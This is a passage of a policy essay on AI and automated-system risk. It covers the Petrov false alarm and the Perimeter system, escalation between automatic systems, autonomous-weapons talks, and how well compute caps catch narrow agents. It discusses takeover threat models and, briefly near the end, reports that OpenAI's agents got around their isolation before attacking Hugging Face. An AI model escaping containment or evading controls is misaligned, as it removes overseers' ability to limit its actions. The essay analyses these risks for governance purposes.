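A second sensor would help a lot if its errors were independent of the first one's. Both would then give a false alarm on the same day only once in a million days, and the probability of a real attack when both gave an alarm would be about 91 percent. A flaw shared by both sensors would remove most of this benefit, as it would for identical controllers in a power grid.

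The best-known false alarm happened on September 26, 1983, less than four weeks after a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at a command centre near Moscow when a new satellite system reported that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. Petrov told his superiors it was a false alarm. Investigators later concluded that the system had mistaken sunlight reflecting off high clouds for missiles.

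Petrov doubted the warning because he didn't think the United States would start a nuclear war with only five missiles, he knew that the satellite system was new, and ground radar had detected nothing. Engineers could have programmed a computer to wait for radar confirmation. They could also have programmed it to require a minimum number of missiles, but only if they had thought of it beforehand. Petrov could use what he knew about American strategy and unreliable new equipment in a situation that nobody had prepared him for.

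Broad world knowledge prevented a mistake here, although it would also make an AI system more capable of takeover. The satellite system had no information about how a country would begin a nuclear war, so it couldn't detect that the attack it reported made no sense. If the Soviet Union had given it launch authority, its narrowness would have made it more dangerous.

Petrov's decision may not have been the only thing that prevented a war. He could not launch missiles himself, and his superiors might have rejected the warning even if he had believed it. He later said he had thought the chance of a real attack was about even.

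His reasoning about the number of missiles would also have failed during an American false alarm on November 9, 1979. Computers at the North American air defence command displayed a massive Soviet attack because data from a training exercise had entered the live warning system. Officers checked the satellites and radars directly and found no missiles.

### The Perimeter system

Soviet leaders feared that an American attack would kill them before they could order retaliation, so they built Perimeter, a semi-automatic system that entered service in 1985. As the journalist David Hoffman describes in his 2009 book *The Dead Hand*, leaders could activate the system in a crisis, and it would then check for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory and for a loss of contact with the military command. If it found both, the authority to launch would pass to a few officers in a deep bunker. They could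 fire rockets that would fly over the country and transmit launch orders to the remaining missiles.

The rule for passing on launch authority had only three conditions:

activated AND explosions detected AND contact lost

A device that checks these conditions needs almost no knowledge of the world. Soviet planners considered a fully automatic version but decided to keep people in the final step.

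A human decision is a much weaker safeguard when the person has no independent evidence. Petrov could ask whether ground radar confirmed the satellite warning. Perimeter's officers could have refused to launch, but in a sealed bunker, out of contact with their commanders, they would have known little more than the system's own readings.

Valery Yarynich, a Soviet officer who worked on Perimeter, argued that it made an accidental war less likely because leaders who trusted it to retaliate after an attack would feel less pressure to launch as soon as they received a warning. His argument is plausible because nuclear explosions are much harder to misidentify than a flash seen by a satellite. The Soviet Union kept Perimeter secret, so it could not deter the United States, but it could still reassure Soviet leaders.

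Yarynich's argument depends on leaders leaving the system off except in a crisis, and on the sensors and communication links being reliable. If a fault cut communications during a crisis, two of the three conditions would be met.

### When automatic systems face each other

Two automatic systems can escalate a conflict even if each follows its rule correctly. A harmless example occurred on Amazon in 2011, when two booksellers used programs to price a textbook about flies. One program set its price at 0.9983 times the other seller's price, and the other set its price at about 1.2706 times the first one's. Each round of changes multiplied the prices by

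0.9983 × 1.2706 ≈ 1.268

At that rate, a $100 book would cost about $23 million after 52 rounds. The real price reached almost $23.7 million before someone corrected it. Each rule looks reasonable on its own, and the problem appears only when someone multiplies them.

Military systems could interact in a similar way. Suppose each side's system responds to a threat by preparing a force. If each response is 20 percent larger than the last, the tenth will be about six times the original threat, but if each is 20 percent smaller, the tenth will be about 11 percent of it. Neither government can calculate which will happen without knowing the rule the other side's system follows, which is probably secret.

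Researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, ran a war game for *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (Wong and colleagues, 2020). Teams played countries in a fictional conflict in which both sides had autonomous weapons, and the teams could change how much their weapons did without human approval. Some players gave their weapons more autonomy to show resolve. The speed of the autonomous systems then led to escalation the players had not intended.

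This evidence is suggestive, but it comes from one exploratory game about conventional weapons. People had to imagine how the machines would behave, and players may take more risks when nobody can die. The game is more useful for identifying dangers than for estimating how likely they are. One such danger is increasing autonomy to show resolve, which reduces human control when a mistake would matter most.

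No one can impose a pause on two opposing armies, as an exchange could on trading during the 2010 flash crash, so each army would have to build limits into its own systems and trust the other to do the same.

A conventional conflict could also become nuclear. For example, if an automatic attack damaged the radar or communications that a country used to control its nuclear weapons, its leaders might think a nuclear strike was coming. Maas, Matteucci and Cooke identify six ways in which using AI in, around or against nuclear weapons and their command systems could make escalation more likely.

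### How much depends on authority

Almost all the danger of automatic nuclear launch comes from the authority that people give the system. If the 1983 satellite system had been connected to the missiles, reflected sunlight could have started a war. Because it only displayed warnings on a screen, Petrov could judge whether the alarm was real. Better sensors would also help. In the earlier example, a second independent sensor increases the average time before a mistaken launch from less than three years to about 2,700 years. But taking away the system's launch authority prevents mistaken automatic launches whatever errors the sensors make.

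Dubber and Lazar point out that governments can fit strategic weapons with physical controls and human overrides. These help only before a launch.

The system's abilities matter more in a drone swarm. With software that can find and follow targets, attackers don't need thousands of pilots, some of whom might refuse or tell the police. People still have to build the drones and decide to launch them. In an escalating conflict, the danger comes from several governments each giving their systems authority to respond, so no government can remove it alone.

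### Commitments and talks

The United States, Britain and France publicly committed in 2022 to human control over the use of nuclear weapons. In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people should control the decision to use them. In October 2026, India told a UN committee that it supports the same principle, according to News India Times' *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* (2026).

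Countries have found it harder to agree on a wider rule. In 2025 the UN General Assembly demanded human control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems, including those that use AI. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* records 118 votes for the resolution, 9 against and 44 abstentions. The United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea, all of which have nuclear weapons, voted against it. The resolution covers much more than the decision to launch, so the United States, Britain and France could vote against it without contradicting their earlier commitments.

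These commitments are valuable because they limit authority directly, but they don't give other countries a way to check whether a government has kept them. An inspector can count missiles but might miss a software change that lets a system that advises officers launch without their approval. Even an honest government might gradually leave its officers too little time and information to exercise meaningful control.

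Support for rules on autonomous weapons is broad. In the UN General Assembly, 152 countries voted for a resolution on the subject in 2023, and 166 in 2024, according to Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2024). In October 2026, 163 countries in the Assembly's disarmament committee supported a resolution that called for negotiations.

The main talks on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, where any of the 128 member countries can block an agreement. At its review conference in Geneva in November 2026, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiations on binding rules. About 100 countries wanted such rules fairly soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposal, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*.

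The conference ended on November 21 with a compromise under which a group of government experts will spend two years developing an instrument and recommending whether it should be legally binding (News, *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation*, 2026). UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted countries to conclude a binding agreement by the end of 2026. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement" and said a binding agreement was still possible. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) regretted that the conference had not given a clear mandate to negotiate one.

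The Red Cross wants a ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons and on those that target people, and restrictions on the rest. A ban on targeting people would apply directly to the swarms that Russell fears, but would do less to stop a group willing to break the law. The ban would not cover nuclear launch, because the convention deals only with conventional weapons.

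## What training compute caps catch and miss

A compute cap limits how many operations a developer may use to train a model, whatever the model is for. Officials can therefore enforce it before anyone knows what the model can do, much earlier than the restrictions discussed in the Geneva talks, which are about what armies may do with a weapon. But a cap protects people from narrow agents only if the dangerous ones take a lot of computation to train.

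### Bans and triggers

The strictest proposal is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, California. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, want the United States and China to lead a coalition that stops anyone from building superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. The halt would last until people could build such a system safely, which might take decades. The draft sets these limits:

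| Training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No report or approval needed |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP | Allowed only with approval and monitoring |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
| Further training of a model that predates the treaty, above 10²³ FLOP | Banned |

In the monitored range, developers would have to hand over their code, give supervised access to their data and use only techniques from an approved list. American and Chinese inspectors would be at the training site, and inspectors from either country could refuse permission.

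Any connected group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s, which are common Nvidia AI chips, would have to be in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Scher and colleagues calculate that the chips would take 7.3 days to do 10²² operations and two years to do 10²⁴. Someone with a legal, unmonitored cluster could therefore reach the 10²² threshold but would find 10²⁴ impractical.

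The ban would have covered models that were already common when MIRI wrote the draft. DeepSeek-V3, a language model from China, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models were above 10²⁴ FLOP. Many of them were free to download, so the treaty would let people keep using them. The limit on further training is meant to stop people from improving them much.

The coalition's technical body could make exceptions for activities it considered safe, such as self-driving vehicles and medical technology. An exception could allow training above 10²⁴ FLOP under supervision. The draft restricts research that would make general AI more capable or cheaper to train, but it encourages research on particular applications, including "robotics for specific tasks".

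Aguirre proposes hard caps on the computation used to run AI as well as to train it, because he wants to limit how fast a system can operate. He would also make developers strictly liable for harm from systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence, with exemptions to encourage more limited systems. These rules would give developers a reason to build narrow agents instead of general ones, so the harm narrow agents can do would matter more.

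Existing laws are much weaker. The EU presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses a systemic risk, and requires its developer to assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents. California's SB 53 requires transparency and incident reports from developers who train models with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. Neither law bans any training. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) adds that regulators rely on developers' reported compute figures and have no independent technical way to check them.

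### The condition that caps depend on

*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) gives two conditions for a training limit to work. Training advanced models must require large, monitored clusters, and no model that can be trained below the limit can be dangerous. Barnett counts a model as dangerous if it could cause a catastrophe directly, be modified to cause one, or substantially help people build a model that would.

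The second condition doesn't hold for all narrow agents. Knight Capital's faulty program, the 737 MAX's MCAS and the Slammer worm followed rules that people had written. They took no training compute, so no cap, however low, would cover them.

The trading programs that learned to collude took some training, but very little. Dou and colleagues needed up to six hours on 400 processor cores for a thousand simulations. If each core did 10 billion operations a second, an assumption made here for illustration, the total was

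400 × 21,600 seconds × 10¹⁰ ≈ 9 × 10¹⁶ operations

or about 10¹⁴ for each simulation. Developers could repeat that a hundred million times before they reached MIRI's monitoring threshold.

### A champion drone on a desktop computer

Flying a racing drone is harder because the controller has to deal with real air and motors at the limit of what the drone can do. Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues built Swift, a drone that flies using only its own sensors and computer (*Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning*, 2023). According to Scimex's *Swift AI system can beat professional human drone pilots*, Swift won 15 of 25 races against three human champions and set the fastest time on the course by half a second.

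Swift's controller learned by trial and error in a simulator. The training took 50 minutes on one workstation with an Nvidia RTX 3090, a graphics card sold for video games. The card can do at most about 3.6 × 10¹³ standard operations a second, so its share of the training was at most about

50 × 60 seconds × 3.6 × 10¹³ ≈ 1.1 × 10¹⁷ FLOP

Sixteen H100s running at the speed Scher and colleagues assume could do that many operations in about seven seconds. MIRI's monitoring threshold is about 90,000 times that number, and its ban threshold is about 9 million times that number.

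The estimate leaves out the workstation's main processor, some later training on data from real flights, and a separate network that found the gates in camera images. Even if including them made the total a thousand times as large, it would still be about a hundredth of the monitoring threshold.

| System | Approximate training compute (FLOP) | Under MIRI's limits |
|---|---|---|
| Knight's program, MCAS, Slammer | none | outside the treaty |
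| Simulated trading programs | 10¹⁴ | no oversight |
| Swift's controller | 10¹⁷ | no oversight |
| AlphaFold | 2 × 10²⁰ | no oversight |
| gpt-oss-120B, a language model from OpenAI | 5 × 10²⁴ | banned if new |
| GPT-4 | 2 × 10²⁵ | banned if new |

Swift is not a weapon, and it flew a course it had trained on. Scimex reports that Guido de Croon, in a commentary on the paper, listed wind, changing light and other drones among the problems Swift would have to overcome to beat human pilots anywhere. A drone that hunted people would face the same problems and would also have to recognise its targets. It would need more training than Swift, but it could use much more and still stay below 10²². The method has also spread. *MonoRace* (2026) describes neural-network controllers trained by deep reinforcement learning as the state of the art in drone racing.

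Lowering the cap wouldn't solve this, because a cap low enough to cover Swift would also apply to anyone who used a gaming computer at full speed for an hour.

Caps work much better against agents built on general models. The strongest cyber agents of 2026 are large language models, and MIRI's limit would ban training new models even as modest as gpt-oss-120B. It would therefore stop developers from training better successors from scratch, although people could keep using existing agents.

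Exempting self-driving vehicles could also allow a fairly broad model to be trained, because a reliable car has to predict what people will do, which may require a lot of knowledge. Inspectors would have access to the code and data, so they might notice this, but they would have to examine what the system learned as well as its intended use.

### Fine-tuning and distillation

A cap on one training run doesn't measure the knowledge that a model inherits from earlier ones. The usual estimate of the compute needed to train a language model is

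C ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Suppose a company fine-tunes an existing model with 70 billion parameters on a billion tokens of market data. This takes about 4.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP, less than a twentieth of MIRI's monitoring threshold, and an unmonitored cluster of 16 H100s could finish in less than eight hours. The result is the specialist trading agent described earlier, which has a narrow job but keeps much of the original model's broad knowledge, even though it looks like a small training run under the cap.

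MIRI's limit of 10²³ FLOP on further training would stop someone from greatly extending an old model's abilities, but not from directing the abilities it already has toward a new goal, which usually takes much less training.

Distillation transfers abilities to a new, smaller model. With 10²² FLOP, a developer could train a model with 8 billion parameters on about 200 billion tokens. If a much larger model had written those tokens, the small one could benefit from far more computation than its own training used. Ansari points out that the EU, the United States and Britain all lack an independent technical way to check whether developers have used distillation or fine-tuning to get around a threshold.

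MIRI's approved list could exclude distillation in the monitored range, but nobody would check the techniques used below that range. A small model probably can't learn everything from a large one. That limits anyone who wants a small general system, but it matters much less to someone who wants an agent for only one domain.

A total ban on distillation would also rule out the safer narrow systems that Bengio and colleagues want developers to train on data from a general AI. The risk depends on which abilities a developer transfers, and a count of operations doesn't measure that.

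### More computation at use

Developers can also get more out of a model after training by letting it do more computation on each task. It might write out a long chain of reasoning, or try many answers and keep the best. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, suggests a rule of thumb in which each tenfold increase in computation at use is worth about 0.7 of a tenfold increase in training. A model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP and run with 10,000 times the usual computation would then perform like one trained with

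10^(24 + 0.7 × 4) = 10^26.8 FLOP

which Ord rounds to 10²⁷. The first model would be right at MIRI's limit, and the second would be far above even California's threshold.

The rule can't hold for every task or every amount of computation. Ord notes that many techniques stop improving with more computation after a point, and that getting past that point has taken a lot of research. The gains are largest for long tasks and for problems whose answers are easy to check, such as mathematics and programming. Hacking shares some of these features, since an agent can often test whether an attack works. A racing drone gains almost nothing from more computation, because it has to act within a fraction of a second using whatever chip it can carry.

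Using this much computation also takes time. If an answer normally takes one second, an answer that uses 10,000 times the computation takes about 2 hours and 47 minutes on the same hardware. An attacker who wanted results sooner would need more chips, and Barnett points out that dangerous amounts of computation might be possible only on large clusters that inspectors already monitor. The 16-chip limit therefore helps close this gap, and Aguirre's cap on operation would address it directly.

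A legal threshold that includes computation at use is harder to write. A training threshold classifies a model once. If use counted too, the same model would be legal for one job and illegal for another, so officials would have to monitor what people did with it. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) assesses twenty ways to monitor, verify or restrict the use of AI and finds that commercial versions of the technology behind fifteen are already in production. But he rates none of the twenty adequate against a capable state that runs the system itself. States are the most likely builders of military cyber agents, so these methods would be weakest where Dubber and Lazar see the most danger.

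### Falling compute needs

Better algorithms and data let developers reach the same level of ability with fewer operations. Scher and colleagues use a historical estimate that the compute required falls threefold each year. An ability that takes 10²⁴ FLOP today would then take

10²⁴ / 3^t

after t years. It reaches 10²² when 3^t = 100, so

t = ln 100 / ln 3 ≈ 4.2 years

At that point, someone could train the model on 16 H100s in about a week without telling anyone. The rate is very uncertain. Barnett cites estimates from threefold to sixtyfold a year, which make a large difference:

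| Yearly fall in compute needed | Time from 10²⁴ to 10²² FLOP |
|---|---|
| Threefold | 4.2 years |
| Tenfold | 2 years |
| Sixtyfold | 1.1 years |

The compute required may also fall suddenly. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, cut the operations required by a factor of 7.2, equal to almost two years of progress at the threefold annual rate.

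In response, the draft treaty would let officials lower the thresholds, at first for 30 days in an emergency and then for longer if neither the United States nor China objected. It would also restrict research on more efficient training. Scher and colleagues admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but they consider it necessary because home computers would otherwise eventually be powerful enough to train dangerous models, and governments would have to monitor them too.

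The research restrictions would slow the fall in the training compute needed for general AI, but they deliberately exempt research on narrow applications. The two kinds of research are hard to separate when a general method produces a narrow system, as AlphaZero's does. An improvement made for drones might also help train language models. Officials would have to judge what else a technique could do, which its inventor may not know.

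A cap already misses narrow agents that take very little compute to train, so further drops in the compute needed hardly matter for them. Those drops are a more serious problem for cyber agents, whose abilities have mostly come from large models that a cap can cover today.

### How much small models can do

In *Small models, big threats*, Puri (2026), a researcher at RAND, measured how fast small models have improved. Puri collected results for more than 5,000 freely available language models and averaged each model's scores on six tests, including mathematics, science questions and following instructions. The model size needed to average 35 percent fell about tenfold in a year.

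This fall in model size doesn't necessarily mean a fall in training compute. By the formula above, a model with a tenth of the parameters takes as much compute to train if it learns from ten times as many tokens. The result is better evidence about who can run capable models than about who can train them. Puri also warns that developers may have tuned models to do well on such tests without making them more useful, and the highest average score in the data was only 52 percent.

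Puri then estimated how much computing power it would take to run disinformation, targeted email fraud, voice-cloning and deepfake campaigns of the size seen in past cases. Nearly all of them would run on consumer hardware. Ten V100s, an Nvidia chip from 2017, would be enough for even the highest estimates, and someone could buy them second-hand for thousands of dollars. Puri assumed that models with fewer than 30 billion parameters were good enough for these campaigns, but says nobody has fully proved this.

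These harms are serious but far smaller than a global catastrophe. Puri also compared the campaigns with five legitimate jobs: recognising objects for self-driving cars, predicting protein structures, transcribing calls, detecting spam and training recommendation systems. Each took more computing power than any of the harmful campaigns, so a threshold low enough to block the campaigns would also block all five jobs.

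Puri expects limits on computing power to help more against drone swarms, because more drones do more harm. Whether they help depends on how the limits count chips. If each drone carried a chip that did a trillion operations a second, about 16,000 drones would have as much computing power as 16 H100s. MIRI's draft counts chips as one cluster if they are in the same place or work together over a fast enough network. A stockpile in a warehouse might count as a cluster, if its processors counted as AI chips, but drones that had left the warehouse and flew independently would not.

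### Biological design models

Some narrow systems are dangerous even though they aren't agents. A biological design model learns patterns in proteins or genetic sequences and proposes new ones. It might help a person design a virus, although it doesn't pursue a goal over many steps and can't make what it designs.

The United States once set a lower reporting threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequences. President Biden's October 2023 executive order required developers to report training above 10²³ FLOP for these models and above 10²⁶ FLOP for others, as Rahman (2026) describes in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

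A threshold a thousand times lower makes sense for a specialised model because all its training is on one subject. It also shows that compute rules can depend on a model's purpose. But training AlphaFold took only a five-hundredth of the compute needed to reach the lower threshold, so a model can be very skilled at a biological task and still fall below it.

The word "mainly" left another gap. If a developer trained a general model with 10²⁵ FLOP and used biological sequences for 5 percent of the training, the model would get 5 × 10²³ FLOP of biological training, five times the special threshold. The developer still wouldn't have to report the model, because biological data would be a small part of its training and the total would be below 10²⁶ FLOP.

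A similar threshold for drones would be much less useful because a limit near 10¹⁷ FLOP would cover students and hobbyists everywhere, while a biological threshold covers a fairly small number of laboratories and companies. With biology, governments can also intervene after a virus has been designed. Puri points out that making the virus still requires a laboratory, so governments can guard the materials and equipment as well as the models.

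### The case for caps

Supporters of caps can accept nearly all of this, because they are worried about a different danger. Scher and colleagues list war, large cyberattacks, biological weapons and police-state oppression among the risks of AI, but think humanity could probably survive them. Their limits are meant to prevent an AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, which is the draft's working definition of superintelligence. Like a chess program, a racing drone trained on a desktop computer is far from having that ability.

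The argument that takeover requires broad world knowledge supports aiming compute caps at large training runs. If the argument is right, a system that knows only how to fly a drone can't outwit the people trying to stop it, however well it flies. AI that is both broad and highly capable has so far needed a lot of training compute, so a cap can miss almost every narrow agent and still cover the systems that might take over.

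This defence is strong if new systems have to learn their broad knowledge through large training runs, but weaker if developers can start from existing models. Scher and colleagues judged in August 2025 that existing models were not obviously capable enough to greatly speed up the creation of superintelligence. OpenAI's agents have since broken into Hugging Face, and a treaty signed now would leave more capable models in use than one signed then. Barnett warns that once someone has trained a catastrophically dangerous model, governments would have to control its use, which is much harder. Training a leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but running it takes only a few, and other countries could never be sure that every copy was gone.

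Scher and colleagues would rather limit what models can do than how much compute they take. Because nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training, they chose low compute limits. This is reasonable for a danger that people couldn't recover from, although it means giving up many models that would have been harmless.

The judgement that people would survive the other risks is less satisfying, because Scher and colleagues give no estimate for it and "survive" can include a nuclear war that kills billions of people. Someone who mainly wants to prevent extinction or permanent disempowerment may accept leaving those risks to other treaties, but preventing 10 million deaths as well requires other rules.

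### Limits on what a system may control

An alternative to compute caps is to regulate what people allow a system to do. Orders above a set value can be blocked before they reach an exchange, and governments can keep the decision to launch nuclear weapons in human hands. These rules apply equally to a program with no training and to one trained with 10²⁶ FLOP. They also limit how much damage a malfunctioning narrow agent can do before someone stops it.

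The EU's AI Act includes the broadest rules of this kind. Besides its compute threshold, it has a category of "high-risk" systems, defined by their use. The category includes AI that serves as a safety component in road traffic or in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. Providers will have to manage risks, keep records, and design systems that people can oversee and that resist errors and attacks.

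These duties don't apply yet. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), a law that took effect in July 2026 postponed them to December 2, 2027 for systems in listed uses such as electricity supply, and to August 2, 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules. A learned controller could therefore run part of a European power grid for more than a year before the duties apply.

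The Act's rules also leave out several of the systems that have caused the most concern. They exclude AI used only for military, defence or national security purposes, so they don't cover drone swarms or military cyber agents. Trading programs aren't on the high-risk list, although financial regulators have their own rules for them. The Act's definition of AI also excludes software that only follows rules written by people, which would leave out the relays that spread the 2003 blackout.

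Even a complete set of limits on permissions would restrict only the power people delegate to a system, so it would do little against a worm. It would have no effect on a biological design model, which controls nothing. Rules for individual systems also miss harm that many systems cause together while each stays within its limits, as in the flash crash.

The two kinds of rule therefore fail in different places:

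| Danger | Training cap | Limit on what a system may control |
|---|---|---|
| Malfunctioning trading program | no effect | works well if the limit blocks orders automatically |
| Automatic nuclear launch | no effect | works if governments comply, but is hard to verify |
| Drone swarm built by an illegal group | almost no effect | little effect |
| Simple worm | no effect | little effect, since it takes control without permission |
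| Biological design model | some effect with a special threshold | no effect |
| New general agent that could escape control | strong effect if training needs a large cluster | works until the agent gets around it |

For the dangers in the middle of the table, governments would have to rely on other measures, such as patching software, guarding laboratories and controlling explosives.

Limits on what a system can control are also least reliable for the most capable systems. A faulty trading program won't look for a way around a block on its orders, because it contains no information about the block. OpenAI's agents found a way around their isolation before they attacked Hugging Face. A regulator who relied only on permissions would have to assume that future agents like these would stay within them.
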